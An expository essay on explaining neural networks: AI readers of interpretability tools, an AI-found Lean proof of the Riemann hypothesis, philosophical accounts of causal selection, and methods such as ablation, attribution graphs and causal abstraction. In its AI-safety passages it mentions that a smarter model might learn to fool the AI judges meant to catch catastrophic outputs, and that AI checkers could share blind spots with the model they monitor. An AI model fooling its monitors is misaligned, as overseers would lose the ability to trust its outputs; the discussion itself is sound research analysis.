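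Karvonen and colleagues then tested AI agents as readers by having them predict what the edits in these experiments would do. Some had only the transcript of the original conversation, while others also had tools that interpret the model's activations. The agents with the tools predicted no better than the others.

As in van der Waa and colleagues' experiment with people, extra information did not lead to better predictions. The activations could still contain something useful, since the tools may have extracted the wrong things or the transcript may have been enough for these questions. But anyone who expects AI readers to benefit from internal details that people can't use will need better evidence than this result.

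AI readers have done better with mathematics. In November 2026, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that people using several AI models reported problems in the argument within about eight hours.

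### Seventeen million lines of proof

On the day Vakil posted the draft, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the same result that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof settles the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, along with a more general version. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, with no version for people to read.

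By the next day, mathematicians could be sure that the hypothesis was true. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses full confidence in the proof and looks forward to work that will explain its ideas. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how well people had "digested" them and put this one last. He expected the digestion to take some time.

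Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version about 220 times shorter. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this version has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. The readable edition is roughly four times as long, which is further evidence that compression and intelligibility are different.

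Making the proof understandable also requires choosing what to include. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument in 14 components for human readers. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the 22 November draft does not fully prove 13 of the statements it relies on. None of this work is necessary for people who only want to know whether the hypothesis is true.

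The comparison with neural networks is limited, because a proof is not a causal explanation. No intervention could change whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, so its truth has no causes. Two completely different proofs of a theorem can both be valid, but the small network either counts its inputs or compares them, and an account that gets this wrong is false even if it predicts every output correctly. So a checker can verify a proof about a network's outputs without confirming any account of how the network produces them.

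### Whether the machine answered the right question

A proof can pass a computer's check and still prove the wrong statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, people dealt with this risk by separating the statement from the proof. Experts had already examined the statement carefully in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. People had to understand the statement but not the 17 million lines of code, which a computer could check.

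Another AI result, on the equations of fluid flow, shows why this precaution matters. It came with both a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two did not correspond, so the successful computer check gave no assurance about the written argument.

Questions about AI systems are usually much harder to state formally. "The model outputs the largest number" is easy to write in a formal language, but "the model does nothing catastrophic" is not. ARC suggests that a group of AI systems could judge whether outputs are catastrophic, but acknowledges that a smarter model might learn to fool them. Winer describes the question of what to align a model to as the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. Inputs are also hard to specify. Wu and colleagues assume that they follow a simple mathematical distribution, but no formula describes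 what people will ask a chatbot.

The machine-readable approach still seems to require people to understand the question well enough to know what an answer would mean. This is a weaker requirement than understanding the explanation, but for AI safety it may be harder to meet.

### Whether a machine reader only moves the problem

If one AI system reads an explanation of another and concludes that the other is safe, people have to trust the system that read it. If they need an explanation of that system too, and only a third system can read it, they seem to be no better off.

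This regress ends if people can understand one of the readers. A proof checker is a good place to stop, because it applies a fixed set of logical rules and needs no built-in facts about prime numbers. Programmers have independently written several for Lean, in different programming languages. Two of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof come with their own formal proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. A person can understand why such a checker is reliable without following any of the proofs it checks.

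ARC's estimators are less secure. Wu and colleagues proved limits on their method's average error, but only for random networks and under certain assumptions. For trained networks, ARC would not require the estimator to verify the explanation it receives. Training might select weights that give the network a very unusual average output. An algorithm that tracked the training could record this but might have no short way to prove it. ARC would instead rely on guarantees that hold on average over the randomness in training. Requiring verification could multiply the estimator's running time by the number of parameters, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible in practice.

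The regress is most serious when the reader is a large language model. Developers can test whether its predictions about other models are correct, as Karvonen and colleagues did, but then they are trusting it because of how it behaved in the cases they tested. ARC's programme exists because a model might behave well in those cases and badly in others.

People trust human experts without being able to explain how their brains work, as a defender could point out, but experts who check one another's work have usually learned in different ways and have different interests. An AI reader may come from the same company as the model it is checking and share much of its training data, so both could have the same blind spot. Using readers from several developers would reduce this risk, though it would not give the kind of assurance that a proof checker can.

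## How philosophers decide which causes are relevant

An explanation for a proof checker leaves out some causes, just as an explanation for a person does, so both need a standard for which causes to include. Philosophers call this choice causal selection. They disagree about whether it depends only on facts about the system or also on the people who ask for and receive the explanation. If it depends only on the system, a program could in principle identify the relevant parts of a network without reference to what people can understand.

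### Background conditions and fine detail

Franklin-Hall's *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* distinguishes two ways explanations leave things out. Horizontal selection separates the causes an explanation cites from the background conditions it omits. If someone drops a lit cigarette in a forest, people explain the fire by citing the cigarette and not the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Vertical selection is the choice of how much detail to give about the cited causes. An ecologist may explain why a county has so many foxes by citing a spring boom in rabbits, without recording where each rabbit hopped or which fox ate it.

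An explanation of the bank's refusal would involve both choices. It might omit units that behave the same way for every applicant and round off the activations of the units it cites.

Philosophers have mostly treated the question of how detailed an explanation should be separately from the question of which background conditions it can omit. Many think there is an objectively right level of detail, even if they disagree about what it is, but regard leaving out background conditions as a matter of convenience. Franklin-Hall thinks this separation was a mistake and proposes a single standard for both.

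### Caprice, audience or principle

In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions it needed, and he called people's habit of singling one out "capricious". People often leave a condition out only because everyone takes it for granted. David Lewis similarly thought that people draw "invidious distinctions" between causes that are equally real. On this view, an explanation of a fire that cited the oxygen in the air would be odd but no less correct.

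People choose causes too consistently for their choices to be arbitrary. Almost everyone would explain the forest fire by citing the cigarette, and developmental biologists routinely leave out the machinery that all cells use to read their genes.

Potochnik claims in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* that which causes are relevant depends on the research programme in which someone seeks the explanation. A programme includes an interest in certain phenomena, ideas about which causes are at work, and methods for representing them. Harris sparrows, for example, vary in colour within a single flock, and dark birds usually drive pale ones away from food. A biologist who uses game theory may explain the mixture by saying that dark birds get more food but risk injury from other dark birds, so both types can do equally well. Another biologist may cite the genes and environment that make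 an individual bird dark or pale. Potochnik argues that both are explaining why the flock is mixed rather than uniform, but that each would consider the other's answer irrelevant.

Ross objects that if the quality of an explanation depends on its audience, it is unclear how scientists could settle a disagreement between audiences. Ross would say that only the communication of an explanation depends on the audience, and that no audience determines whether a virus causes measles. The second claim is true, but Potochnik doesn't deny it. They disagree about which of the many real causes of measles belong in the explanation.

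Ross, like Woodward, holds instead that principles guide which causes scientists select. Scientists choose what to explain, but largely objective considerations then determine which causes explain it.

### How the question fixes what is relevant

Fruit flies normally have brick-red eyes, which contain red and brown pigments. Flies without a working copy of the gene called *white* have neither pigment, so that gene helps explain why normal eyes are brick-red rather than white. Flies without a working copy of the gene *scarlet* lack only the brown pigment, so that gene helps explain why normal eyes are brick-red rather than scarlet. A request for an explanation can easily leave out this kind of contrast. Ross (2025), in *Explanation in Biology*, points out that someone who asks why a guinea pig has spots on its trunk might be asking why it has spots there rather than a solid colour, why the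 spots are on its trunk rather than its legs, or why this guinea pig has them rather than another one.

The philosopher C. Kenneth Waters makes a similar point about populations, which Franklin-Hall illustrates with a red-eyed fly. If some of the flies around it have purple eyes, and the flies differ in only one gene, that gene explains why this fly's eyes are red. If biologists instead compare the same fly with genetically identical flies that grew up at different temperatures, and temperature also affects eye colour, then temperature is the explanation. Waters calls the causes that actually vary within the chosen population its actual difference makers.

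The loan customer could use either kind of comparison. Her income may explain why the bank refused her but approved a richer neighbour, and her postcode may explain why it approved someone across town with the same income.

Potochnik thinks that the contrast doesn't fully determine which explanation is best. Suppose someone asks why a spoonful of salt dissolved in a glass of water rather than settling at the bottom. For most people, a good answer is that sodium, like all alkali metals, has loosely bound outer electrons. A chemist who already knows this but thought the water could hold no more salt needs to hear that the water had been standing in the sun and that warm water can hold more. The outcome, the contrast and the causes are the same in both cases, but the best explanation is different.

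A defender of principled selection could reply that the chemist has asked a narrower question, which takes the chemistry of sodium as given. Strevens calls a set of facts held fixed in this way a "framework". A program given the same question and framework should give the same answer as a person. The chemist's knowledge therefore seems to affect the explanation by changing which question is asked, not what counts as a good answer to it.

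Franklin-Hall is dissatisfied with accounts that always rely on a population or framework to determine which causes are relevant. When a brick breaks a window, people cite the brick and not the absence of a wall in front of the glass, without mentioning any population or framework. Someone could always claim that the question contained an unspoken population or framework, but that makes such accounts very hard to test. They also don't explain why people keep choosing the same frameworks.

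### A pigeon that pecks at red

An example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo (1992) has become a standard test of accounts of vertical selection. A trainer has taught a pigeon to peck at targets of any shade of red but no other colour. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. "The target was red" seems to explain the peck better than "the target was scarlet", because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

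Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, adds a rival explanation that is too abstract. Suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had tickled its chin or offered it food. We could then explain the peck by saying that the target was red, or someone tickled the pigeon's chin, or someone offered it food. This covers more of the possible causes of a peck, but it is a worse explanation than "the target was red" because it doesn't specify which of them occurred. A good account of relevance should prefer "red" both to "scarlet" and to "red, or tickled, or offered food".

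### Removing detail until the outcome no longer follows

Strevens begins with the physical influences on an event and pares them down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the starting point is a set of premises that entail the event, arranged so that the deduction runs from causes to effects. For the pigeon, the procedure might go like this:

1. Start with premises from which the peck follows: the target is scarlet, the lights are on, the pigeon pecks at any red target it can see, and the laboratory has green walls.
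2. Remove the premise about the walls. The peck still follows, so the walls are irrelevant.
3. Remove the premise about the target. The peck no longer follows, so put the premise back.
4. Weaken "scarlet" to "red". The peck still follows, so keep the weaker premise.
5. Weaken "red" to "coloured". The peck no longer follows, so return to "red".

The factors that remain made a difference to whether the pigeon pecked. The exact shade may have affected details of the peck, such as its timing, but the question is not about those details.

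Nothing so far stops the procedure from abstracting too much. If the premises include what the pigeon does when someone tickles or feeds it, the procedure can replace "red" with "red, or tickled, or offered food", and the peck will still follow from the premises. Strevens therefore requires causes to be cohesive, meaning that the different ways in which a cause could occur must be neighbours in the space of possibilities that fundamental physics describes. Shades of red presumably meet this requirement, because one can pass gradually from scarlet to crimson, but a red target and a tickle do not. Physics therefore sets the limit on abstraction, regardless of who reads the explanation.

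Strevens's procedure also keeps the lights, because the peck wouldn't follow without them. He can treat them as background only by putting them in the framework, so that the question becomes why the pigeon pecked given that the lights were on. The person asking therefore has to help identify the background conditions, although the procedure can handle fine detail without their input.

Potochnik thinks it is too strict to require that the causes entail the event. Suppose the pigeon pecks at only 95 of every 100 red targets because it is sometimes distracted. The target's being red would no longer entail the peck, but it would still explain it fairly well. Potochnik asks only that an explanation satisfy

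Pr(E | C_expl) ≈ Pr(E | C),

where E is the event, C_expl is the causal information in the explanation, and C is the event's full causal history. If the full history made this peck certain, the two probabilities are 0.95 and 1, which seems close enough.

The formula also rules out some explanations. Potochnik imagines a woman, Laura, with a gene variant that makes people more likely to start smoking under social stress. The variant is a real influence, but the probability that Laura would smoke given the variant alone is far lower than the probability given her full history. So even on Potochnik's account, a cause is not an adequate explanation just because it is the focus of a research programme.

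### Matching the cause to the effect

Under Woodward's standard of proportionality, an explanation should describe the cause in enough detail to show accurately when the effect would have been different. It should not distinguish between states of the cause that lead to the same effect. Applying this standard to the pigeon requires specifying the alternative to the cited cause.

| Cause cited | Alternative | What the explanation implies |
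|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | Any other colour | Crimson would have prevented the peck, which is false |
| Scarlet | Cyan | Cyan would have prevented the peck, which is true, but nothing follows about other colours |
| The exact shade | Every other shade, listed separately | The right result for every colour, with many distinctions that make no difference |
| Red | Any colour that is not red | The right result for every colour |

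The account that cites red does best because it covers every colour and makes only the one distinction that matters.

Woodward has also proposed a standard called conditional irrelevance. A detail is conditionally irrelevant if changing it makes no further difference to the outcome as long as certain other variables keep their values. If the target stays red, changing it from scarlet to crimson doesn't affect whether the pigeon pecks. In the 20-input version of the small network, it doesn't matter which inputs are on as long as the number of them stays the same.

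An explanation may leave out a conditionally irrelevant detail, but it is less clear that it must. *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* (Blanchard 2020) reports that Woodward once required explanations to avoid distinctions that make no difference, but dropped the requirement because of a counterexample from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose Y is 6 if X is 3 and also if X is 22. If X was 3, it seems fine to say that Y was 6 because X was 3, and no better to say that Y was 6 because X was either 3 or 22.

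On Woodward's revised view, there is no deep reason to prefer either "red" or the full list of shades over the other. A program with enough memory might therefore do equally well with either. Blanchard is not convinced that Woodward needed to give up the requirement.

### Weighing detail against stability

In Franklin-Hall's causal economy account, the best explanation cites the causes that give the largest stability boost relative to how much the explanation specifies. The stability boost is the extent to which those causes make the event likely to happen even if other things had been different. Franklin-Hall measures how much an explanation specifies by the number of ways the world might be that it rules out.

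To find the stability boost, one imagines many worlds that differ from the actual one through small physical changes at an earlier time, and counts those in which the event still happens. One then restores the cited cause wherever the changes removed it, and counts again. The boost is the difference between the two counts.

Franklin-Hall does not apply this account to the pigeon, but some invented numbers show how it would work. Suppose there are 1,000 such worlds. The lights are on in 990, and the target is red in 300 of those, so the pigeon pecks in 300 worlds. The target is also red in three of the ten worlds where the lights are off.

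- Making the target red in every world produces a peck in all 990 lit worlds, a boost of 690.
- Turning on the lights in every world adds only the three dark worlds that already had a red target, a boost of 3.
- Making the target scarlet in every world also gives a boost of 690, but "scarlet" costs more than "red" because it rules out more possibilities.

"Red" therefore ranks above both "the lights were on", which is a background condition, and "scarlet", which is unnecessarily detailed. The main attraction of the account is that it uses the same calculation to rule out both kinds of answer.

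Franklin-Hall's account also explains why a condition can be background in one case and a cause in another. In a forest, oxygen is almost certain to be present whatever else changes, so citing it adds little stability to an explanation of a fire. In a factory that normally keeps oxygen out, it could easily have been absent, so its presence is a good explanation of a fire. Similarly, biologists explain a turtle's sex by the temperature of its egg and a mammal's sex by its chromosomes, even though both animals need suitable genes and a suitable environment. Franklin-Hall attributes these differences to the causes themselves, not to what people find normal or interesting.

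"Red, or tickled, or offered food" is a problem here too. It is more economical than "red" because it rules out fewer possibilities and gives about the same boost or more. Franklin-Hall excludes it by adding a version of Strevens's cohesion requirement, so economy alone does not identify the right level of abstraction.

### Three kinds of control

Ross thinks of causes as handles that give control over their effects, and proposes three criteria for choosing among them. An explanatory cause must provide minimal control, meaning that some change to it would change the outcome. It should also come close to providing ideal control, which is fast, strong and stable. Finally, an explanation improves if it provides more control by including the steps between the initial cause and the outcome.

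Requiring minimal control rules out many factors. Measles patients need oxygen, but Ross says oxygen does not explain why some living people have measles and others do not, because without it there would be no living people to compare. The Big Bang is ruled out for the same reason. The argument depends heavily on the exact question, since oxygen would be relevant to why the patients are alive.

Ideal control comes in degrees. A diet without vitamin C leads to scurvy with high probability across different climates, exercise habits and genes, so it is a strong and stable cause. An unhealthy diet is a weaker cause of heart disease, because many people who eat badly never develop it. Biologists therefore add other causes, such as genes and lack of exercise, until the combined causes give stronger control.

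These criteria would probably favour the colour of the target as the cause of the pigeon's peck. Changing red to green stops the peck, while changing scarlet to crimson has no effect. The colour acts within seconds, makes the peck very likely, and works in many different surroundings. The lights also give some control over the peck, but a peck is much less likely after turning them on than after showing a red target. A fuller explanation would add what happens in the pigeon's eyes and brain. Ross would describe these steps at roughly the same level of detail as the colour and the peck, so saying that certain nerve cells respond to red would be enough, without tracking every molecule.

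However, the three criteria do not obviously exclude "red, or tickled, or offered food". Ensuring that none of these events happens would prevent the peck quickly and reliably, so the combination seems to give excellent control.

### The problem of choosing variables

Franklin-Hall argues that interventionists such as Woodward cannot solve this problem, because they let almost anything count as a variable, provided it can take at least two values. Someone can therefore nearly always construct a variable that satisfies their standards but gives a bad explanation.

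The objection begins with the comparison between scarlet and cyan, which technically satisfies proportionality because scarlet goes with pecking and cyan with not pecking. To exclude it, interventionists can require an explanation to cover all the circumstances that would produce the outcome or its absence. But "red, or tickled, or offered food" covers more of those circumstances than "red" does, so it would count as the better explanation. By the same standard, an ecologist's best explanation for a shortage of rabbits would be "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or disease, or an earthquake" rather than "more foxes".

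Interventionists could add a preference for stable relationships, which depend on few background conditions. The explanation "red" depends on light, while the longer explanation depends on light for the target to work and perhaps moving air for the food to work, so "red" is more stable. But someone can build these conditions into the cause, so that it becomes "the target was red and the lights were on, or someone offered food and the air was moving", and so on for every possible route to a peck. The resulting relationship is as stable as a law of physics because no background conditions remain that could disrupt it, yet it explains almost nothing about why the pigeon pecked.

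Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need some further limit on variables. The limit could be metaphysical, such as a rule that variables must correspond to natural properties, but then someone must say which properties are natural. It could instead be pragmatic, such as the philosopher John Campbell's preference for variables that people can currently manipulate. People can influence a friend's behaviour much more easily by talking to her than by adjusting her neurons, which may be why they favour psychological explanations. Campbell's limit would make relevance depend on human abilities, although not on human understanding.

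Blanchard thinks interventionists already have a better answer. On their view, the purpose of an explanation is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. Someone who knows that the pigeon pecked because the target was red can tell that changing only the target's colour would have prevented the peck. Someone who knows only that at least one of three possible causes was present (a red target, a tickle or food) cannot tell this. For all they know, a tickle caused the peck and the colour made no difference. They might also suspect that removing food would have prevented the peck, when in fact there was no food.

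Moving from "scarlet" to "red" has no such disadvantage. A target can't be two colours all over, so any change that makes the whole target cyan also stops it from being red, whereas tickling and feeding are independent of the target's colour. Blanchard's rule, in effect, is to group together alternative states of one thing but keep independent things apart. Suppose a rock hits a window at 3.8 metres per second and breaks it, and any speed above 3 would have been enough. Saying that the rock was travelling faster than 3 metres per second improves the explanation, but saying that either the rock was travelling faster than that or a bomb went off nearby does not.

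Woodward gives a different reason for keeping the variables apart. A diagram with separate arrows from colour, tickling and food to pecking implies that a blindfold would break only one of the three connections. A diagram that combined the three causes into one variable would leave this information out.

Blanchard's answer seems largely successful for vertical selection, and it relies only on which things can vary independently. But it does not explain why people leave the lights out of their explanations. Turning them off would also have prevented the peck, so by Blanchard's test they are as good a cause as the colour. A complete account would also need something like Franklin-Hall's stability boost, or a question that presupposes the lights are on.

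The answer also applies only to explanations of single events. Blanchard accepts that the whole list of causes, "red, or tickled, or offered food", could be a reasonable answer to why pigeons peck in general, so such a list is not always too abstract.

### When available tools shape the question

Ross has argued elsewhere that causal selection has a pragmatic part and an objective part. Scientists' interests determine their aim, and facts about the causes determine which causes serve that aim best. *Causal selection in context* (2025) argues that the two parts are interdependent, because scientists' aims depend partly on which causes they already know how to find and manipulate.

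People with phenylketonuria, an inherited disease, cannot properly break down phenylalanine, an amino acid in food. Their particular mutation is a poor guide to how severe their symptoms will be, but small changes in how much phenylalanine they eat produce small changes in the symptoms. Patients' diets also actually differ, so by Waters's standards diet should be an excellent explanation. Yet biologists usually cite the gene instead. The paper attributes biologists' wider focus on genes partly to the success of genetic tools, which leads researchers to ask more questions that the same tools can answer.

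The facts may still settle each particular question. For example, the gene may explain why one child is ill when her brother eats the same food and is healthy, and her diet may explain why her symptoms are worse this year than last. The paper does not conclude that selecting genetic causes is unjustified or capricious.

Philosophers usually decide which causes are relevant by collecting successful explanations and looking for what the selected causes have in common. The paper argues that this sample is biased, because the available tools influence which explanations scientists produce, and philosophers "cannot examine successful explanations that we do not have".

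The same worry applies to explanations for machines. Philosophers have based their standards on explanations that human scientists found and could use, so a preference for a few simple causes may partly reflect human limits. If programs had written most of the explanations, philosophers might have set different standards.

### Relevance without a human reader

Once someone has specified an outcome, a contrast, a set of variables and a range of background conditions, the system itself determines which variables make a difference. A program could check this for the small network by changing the variables one at a time and in combination. It could also carry out Strevens's removals or add up Franklin-Hall's costs and benefits. None of these accounts includes a test of whether a person can follow the result.

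These specifications need a source. Ross acknowledges that the relevant timescale depends on the context of inquiry, and that a cause is stable only relative to the conditions people care about. Franklin-Hall takes no position on whether there is an objectively correct way to count possible worlds. Potochnik is therefore right that the causal facts alone do not determine the explanation. But the main thing they leave open is the explanation's purpose, and an engineer could give a program a purpose. A program that monitors a network for faults might need to find causes that act within a single forward pass, even if no one reads its report.

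It may be easier to choose variables without relying on human abilities in a network than in a brain. Campbell's test favours variables that people can currently manipulate, so it would exclude very little in a network, where researchers with access can change any weight or activation. Strevens's requirement is also awkward to apply, because two states that are close together in the physics of a computer chip may be far apart in the calculation the chip performs. Blanchard's rule seems more useful, since a program can test whether two variables can change independently.

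The audience does affect how people should express an explanation. Blanchard imagines two colleagues who both know that the laboratory has a red triangle and a red square. If one asks why the pigeon pecked, the other should say that it saw the red triangle. For someone who has never been in the laboratory, "a red target" is enough. The cause of the peck is the same in both conversations, which fits Ross's distinction between explaining and communicating.

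A standard of relevance that doesn't mention people doesn't guarantee them an explanation they can follow. Franklin-Hall points out that causes with short descriptions usually add little stability to their effects, and that a universe might have contained no causes that both had short descriptions and made their effects stable. People can often grasp complete explanations because such causes do exist. If the bank's network had none, the same standard would still rank the possible explanations of its decision, and the best might be the list of 40,000 units.

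## How researchers select relevant components of a network

To produce a list like the bank's 40,000 units, a program has to find which parts of the network affect the decision. Researchers do this by changing a component while the network runs and checking whether the output changes. They have to choose what to change the component to and how short a list to aim for, and these choices can affect which explanation they get.

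### Ablation and patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution, often by setting its activation to zero. Holding q at 0 in the small network is an ablation.

Setting a unit's activation to zero can be misleading. If the activation lies between 5 and 7 for every input, setting it to 0 puts the network in a state that no input would produce. The output may then change because of that state rather than because of anything the unit normally does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* warns that a measured effect may reflect the intervention procedure.

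Activation patching reduces this risk by replacing a component's value with one it takes on another input. For example, researchers could run the bank's network on the customer's application and on her richer neighbour's, then run hers again with one unit's activation copied from his. If the refusal becomes an approval, that unit carries something that led the network to treat the two applicants differently. The result depends on the comparison, so copying from a different applicant might pick out other units.

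Both methods can miss causes if researchers test components one at a time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two units each copy the network's input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Ablating one unit doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input, but ablating both fixes the output at 0.

Researchers can test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it and counting how often its output differs from the full network's. If two components of equal size, A and B, can each do the same task without the other, then either one passes this test, and so does the pair. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but doesn't decide between A and B, and either choice omits the network's backup.

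Adding interventions on single units distinguishes the tied circuits. When the input is 1, setting A to 0 changes the output of the circuit that contains only A, but not that of the full network. Only the circuit with both units matches the network on every such test. In this case a stricter causal test favours the larger explanation, and a preference for simplicity would have led to a less accurate one.

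The selection also depends on the size of the components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares two kinds of circuit in five language models, one built from large components and the other from single neurons. The large-component circuits were similar across examples of the same task, but also across unrelated tasks. The neuron circuits differed between tasks, but also between examples of the same task. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that many neurons are irrelevant even within components that coarser methods had identified as important. A list of large components may therefore be too vague to explain a particular task, and a list of neurons may be too specific to explain the task in general.

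### How Anthropic prunes its graphs

Language models have far too many components to test every combination, so researchers often start by estimating which ones matter, which takes less computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Anthropic uses. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model produced one piece of output. In one example, the prompt introduces a made-up National Digital Analytics Group and ends with an open bracket and the letter N, and an 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG".

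Most of the graph's nodes are features of a substitute that the researchers train to replace part of the model. They use features because the model's own neurons often respond to several unrelated things. As in a sparse autoencoder, most of these features are inactive at any one time. The largest substitute for the 18-layer model led to the same next piece of text as the original on only about half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which make up the difference exactly but have no interpretation. An edge between two nodes shows how much the first directly adds to the activation of the second.

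Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers prune it as follows:

1. For each node, they convert the incoming edges into shares that add up to 1, ignoring whether each contribution is positive or negative.
2. They calculate each node's influence on the output by multiplying the shares along every path and adding up the results. For example, if a feature supplies 60% of the input to a node that supplies half of the input to the output, that path contributes 30%.
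3. They rank the nodes by influence and keep the highest until these account for about 80% of the total.
4. They rank the remaining edges in a similar way and keep enough to account for about 98% of the remaining influence.

Pruning typically keeps about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges, and the smaller graph still explains about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explained.

The cut-offs depend on a reader, although the ranking does not. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to preserve important paths while cutting the graphs to a "manageable, interpretable size". A program with plenty of memory could use the same ranking and keep 99% of the influence. Craver would regard such cut-offs as a practical convenience.

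A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues combine related features into supernodes. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalization. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Treating them as one is like calling a target red instead of scarlet when the exact shade doesn't matter. A program could check that the features play the same role, but none of the automated methods the researchers tried could produce all the groupings they needed. They grouped the features by hand and call the process "inherently somewhat subjective".

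Because the graph describes a substitute, the researchers check it by intervening on the original model. Over 20 prompts, they found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence that the graph gives one feature over another and the measured effect of ablating the first. When they suppressed Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it were adding two numbers that end in 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning would predict. Predictions also became much less accurate many layers after an intervention.

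Some important causes never enter the graph, so keeping more of the graph would not reveal them. To simplify the calculation, the method holds fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model draws on. The graph therefore misses what induction heads do. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not how the model picked out that name. The graph also leaves out inactive features by default, and sometimes a feature's inactivity is the cause. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for declining to answer, so an explanation of why the model made something up may have to include features that stayed off.

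### From components to an algorithm

A list of components doesn't show what procedure they carry out. Researchers can test a hypothesis about the procedure with causal abstraction, a relation in which a simpler causal model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a more detailed one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present ablation, patching and circuit analysis as special cases of this relation in *Causal Abstraction*. They aim to find algorithms that people can understand, but their definition of the relation doesn't refer to human understanding.

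Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher suspects that it adds a and b first. Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with a network of this kind. The high-level model states the hypothesis: it computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. A map links each variable in the model to a place in the network, for example S to a unit called L. The researcher then performs an interchange intervention, which is activation patching carried out on the model and the network in parallel:

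1. Run both on a base input, (1, 2, 3). In the model, S is 3, and both output 6.
2. Run both on a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the model, S is 9, and both output 15.
3. Run the model on the base input again, but set S to 9. It outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on the base input again, but give L the activation it had on the source input.
5. Compare the outputs. If the network also outputs 12, this is evidence that L plays the role of S.

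This one test is weak evidence that L holds a + b, because the swap would also give 12 if L held b + c (1 + 5 + 6). Each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so swapping any two of them adds 6. The source (4, 5, 10) would distinguish the two hypotheses, since swapping a + b would give 12 and swapping b + c would give 16.

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

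IIA = (1/n) × Σ 1[N(b, s) = H(b, s)],

where n is the number of pairs and the sum runs over all of them. N(b, s) is the network's output on base b after a swap from source s, and H(b, s) is the model's output after the matching swap. The bracket counts as 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't, so IIA is the share of swaps that the model predicts correctly. Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can get every answer right and still have imperfect IIA, because it may solve the task in some other way.

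A variable may correspond to a group of units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that tests whether two inputs, x and y, are the same. One unit computes max(0, x − y) and another max(0, y − x). Neither activation alone is enough to tell whether the inputs are the same, but the two activations are equal only when x and y are equal, so the map assigns both units to the variable "same".

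In trained networks, several variables often share the same units. Suppose the adding network has two units, u = S + 3c and v = S − c, and outputs their average, which is S + c. (This ignores the rule that replaces negative sums with zero.)

| | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 27 | 3 | 15 |
| Base with u copied from the source | 27 | 0 | 13.5 |
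| Base with v copied from the source | 12 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Base with only S copied from the source | 18 | 6 | 12 |

Copying either unit fails to give 12. But the researcher can calculate S as (u + 3v)/4 and c as (u − v)/4, change S from 3 to 9, leave c at 3, and convert both values back into activations. The network then outputs 12, as the hypothesis predicts.

This map is linear, which here means that it only adds and subtracts multiples of the activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard report an experiment on a network trained to detect whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. No grouping of the units fitted the expected algorithm, but a rotation, which is a linear map, did. Researchers can find such maps with distributed alignment search, in which a program adjusts the map until swaps in the network give the outputs that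 the high-level model predicts. The program therefore searches for a map that makes the hypothesis succeed, and with enough maps to choose from, it may find one even when the hypothesis is false.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under certain assumptions any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that each layer's activations identify the input, that each layer can lead to any output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

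The map can be, roughly, a giant lookup table between activations and the algorithm's variables, with entries chosen so that every swap produces the predicted output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting because it requires perfect information about the network and its activations.

They also trained complicated maps in practice. On the task about two pairs of objects, the relevant variables had seemed harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones when using linear maps. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps. A non-linear map also reached more than 80% IIA on a network with random weights, which had not learned the task.

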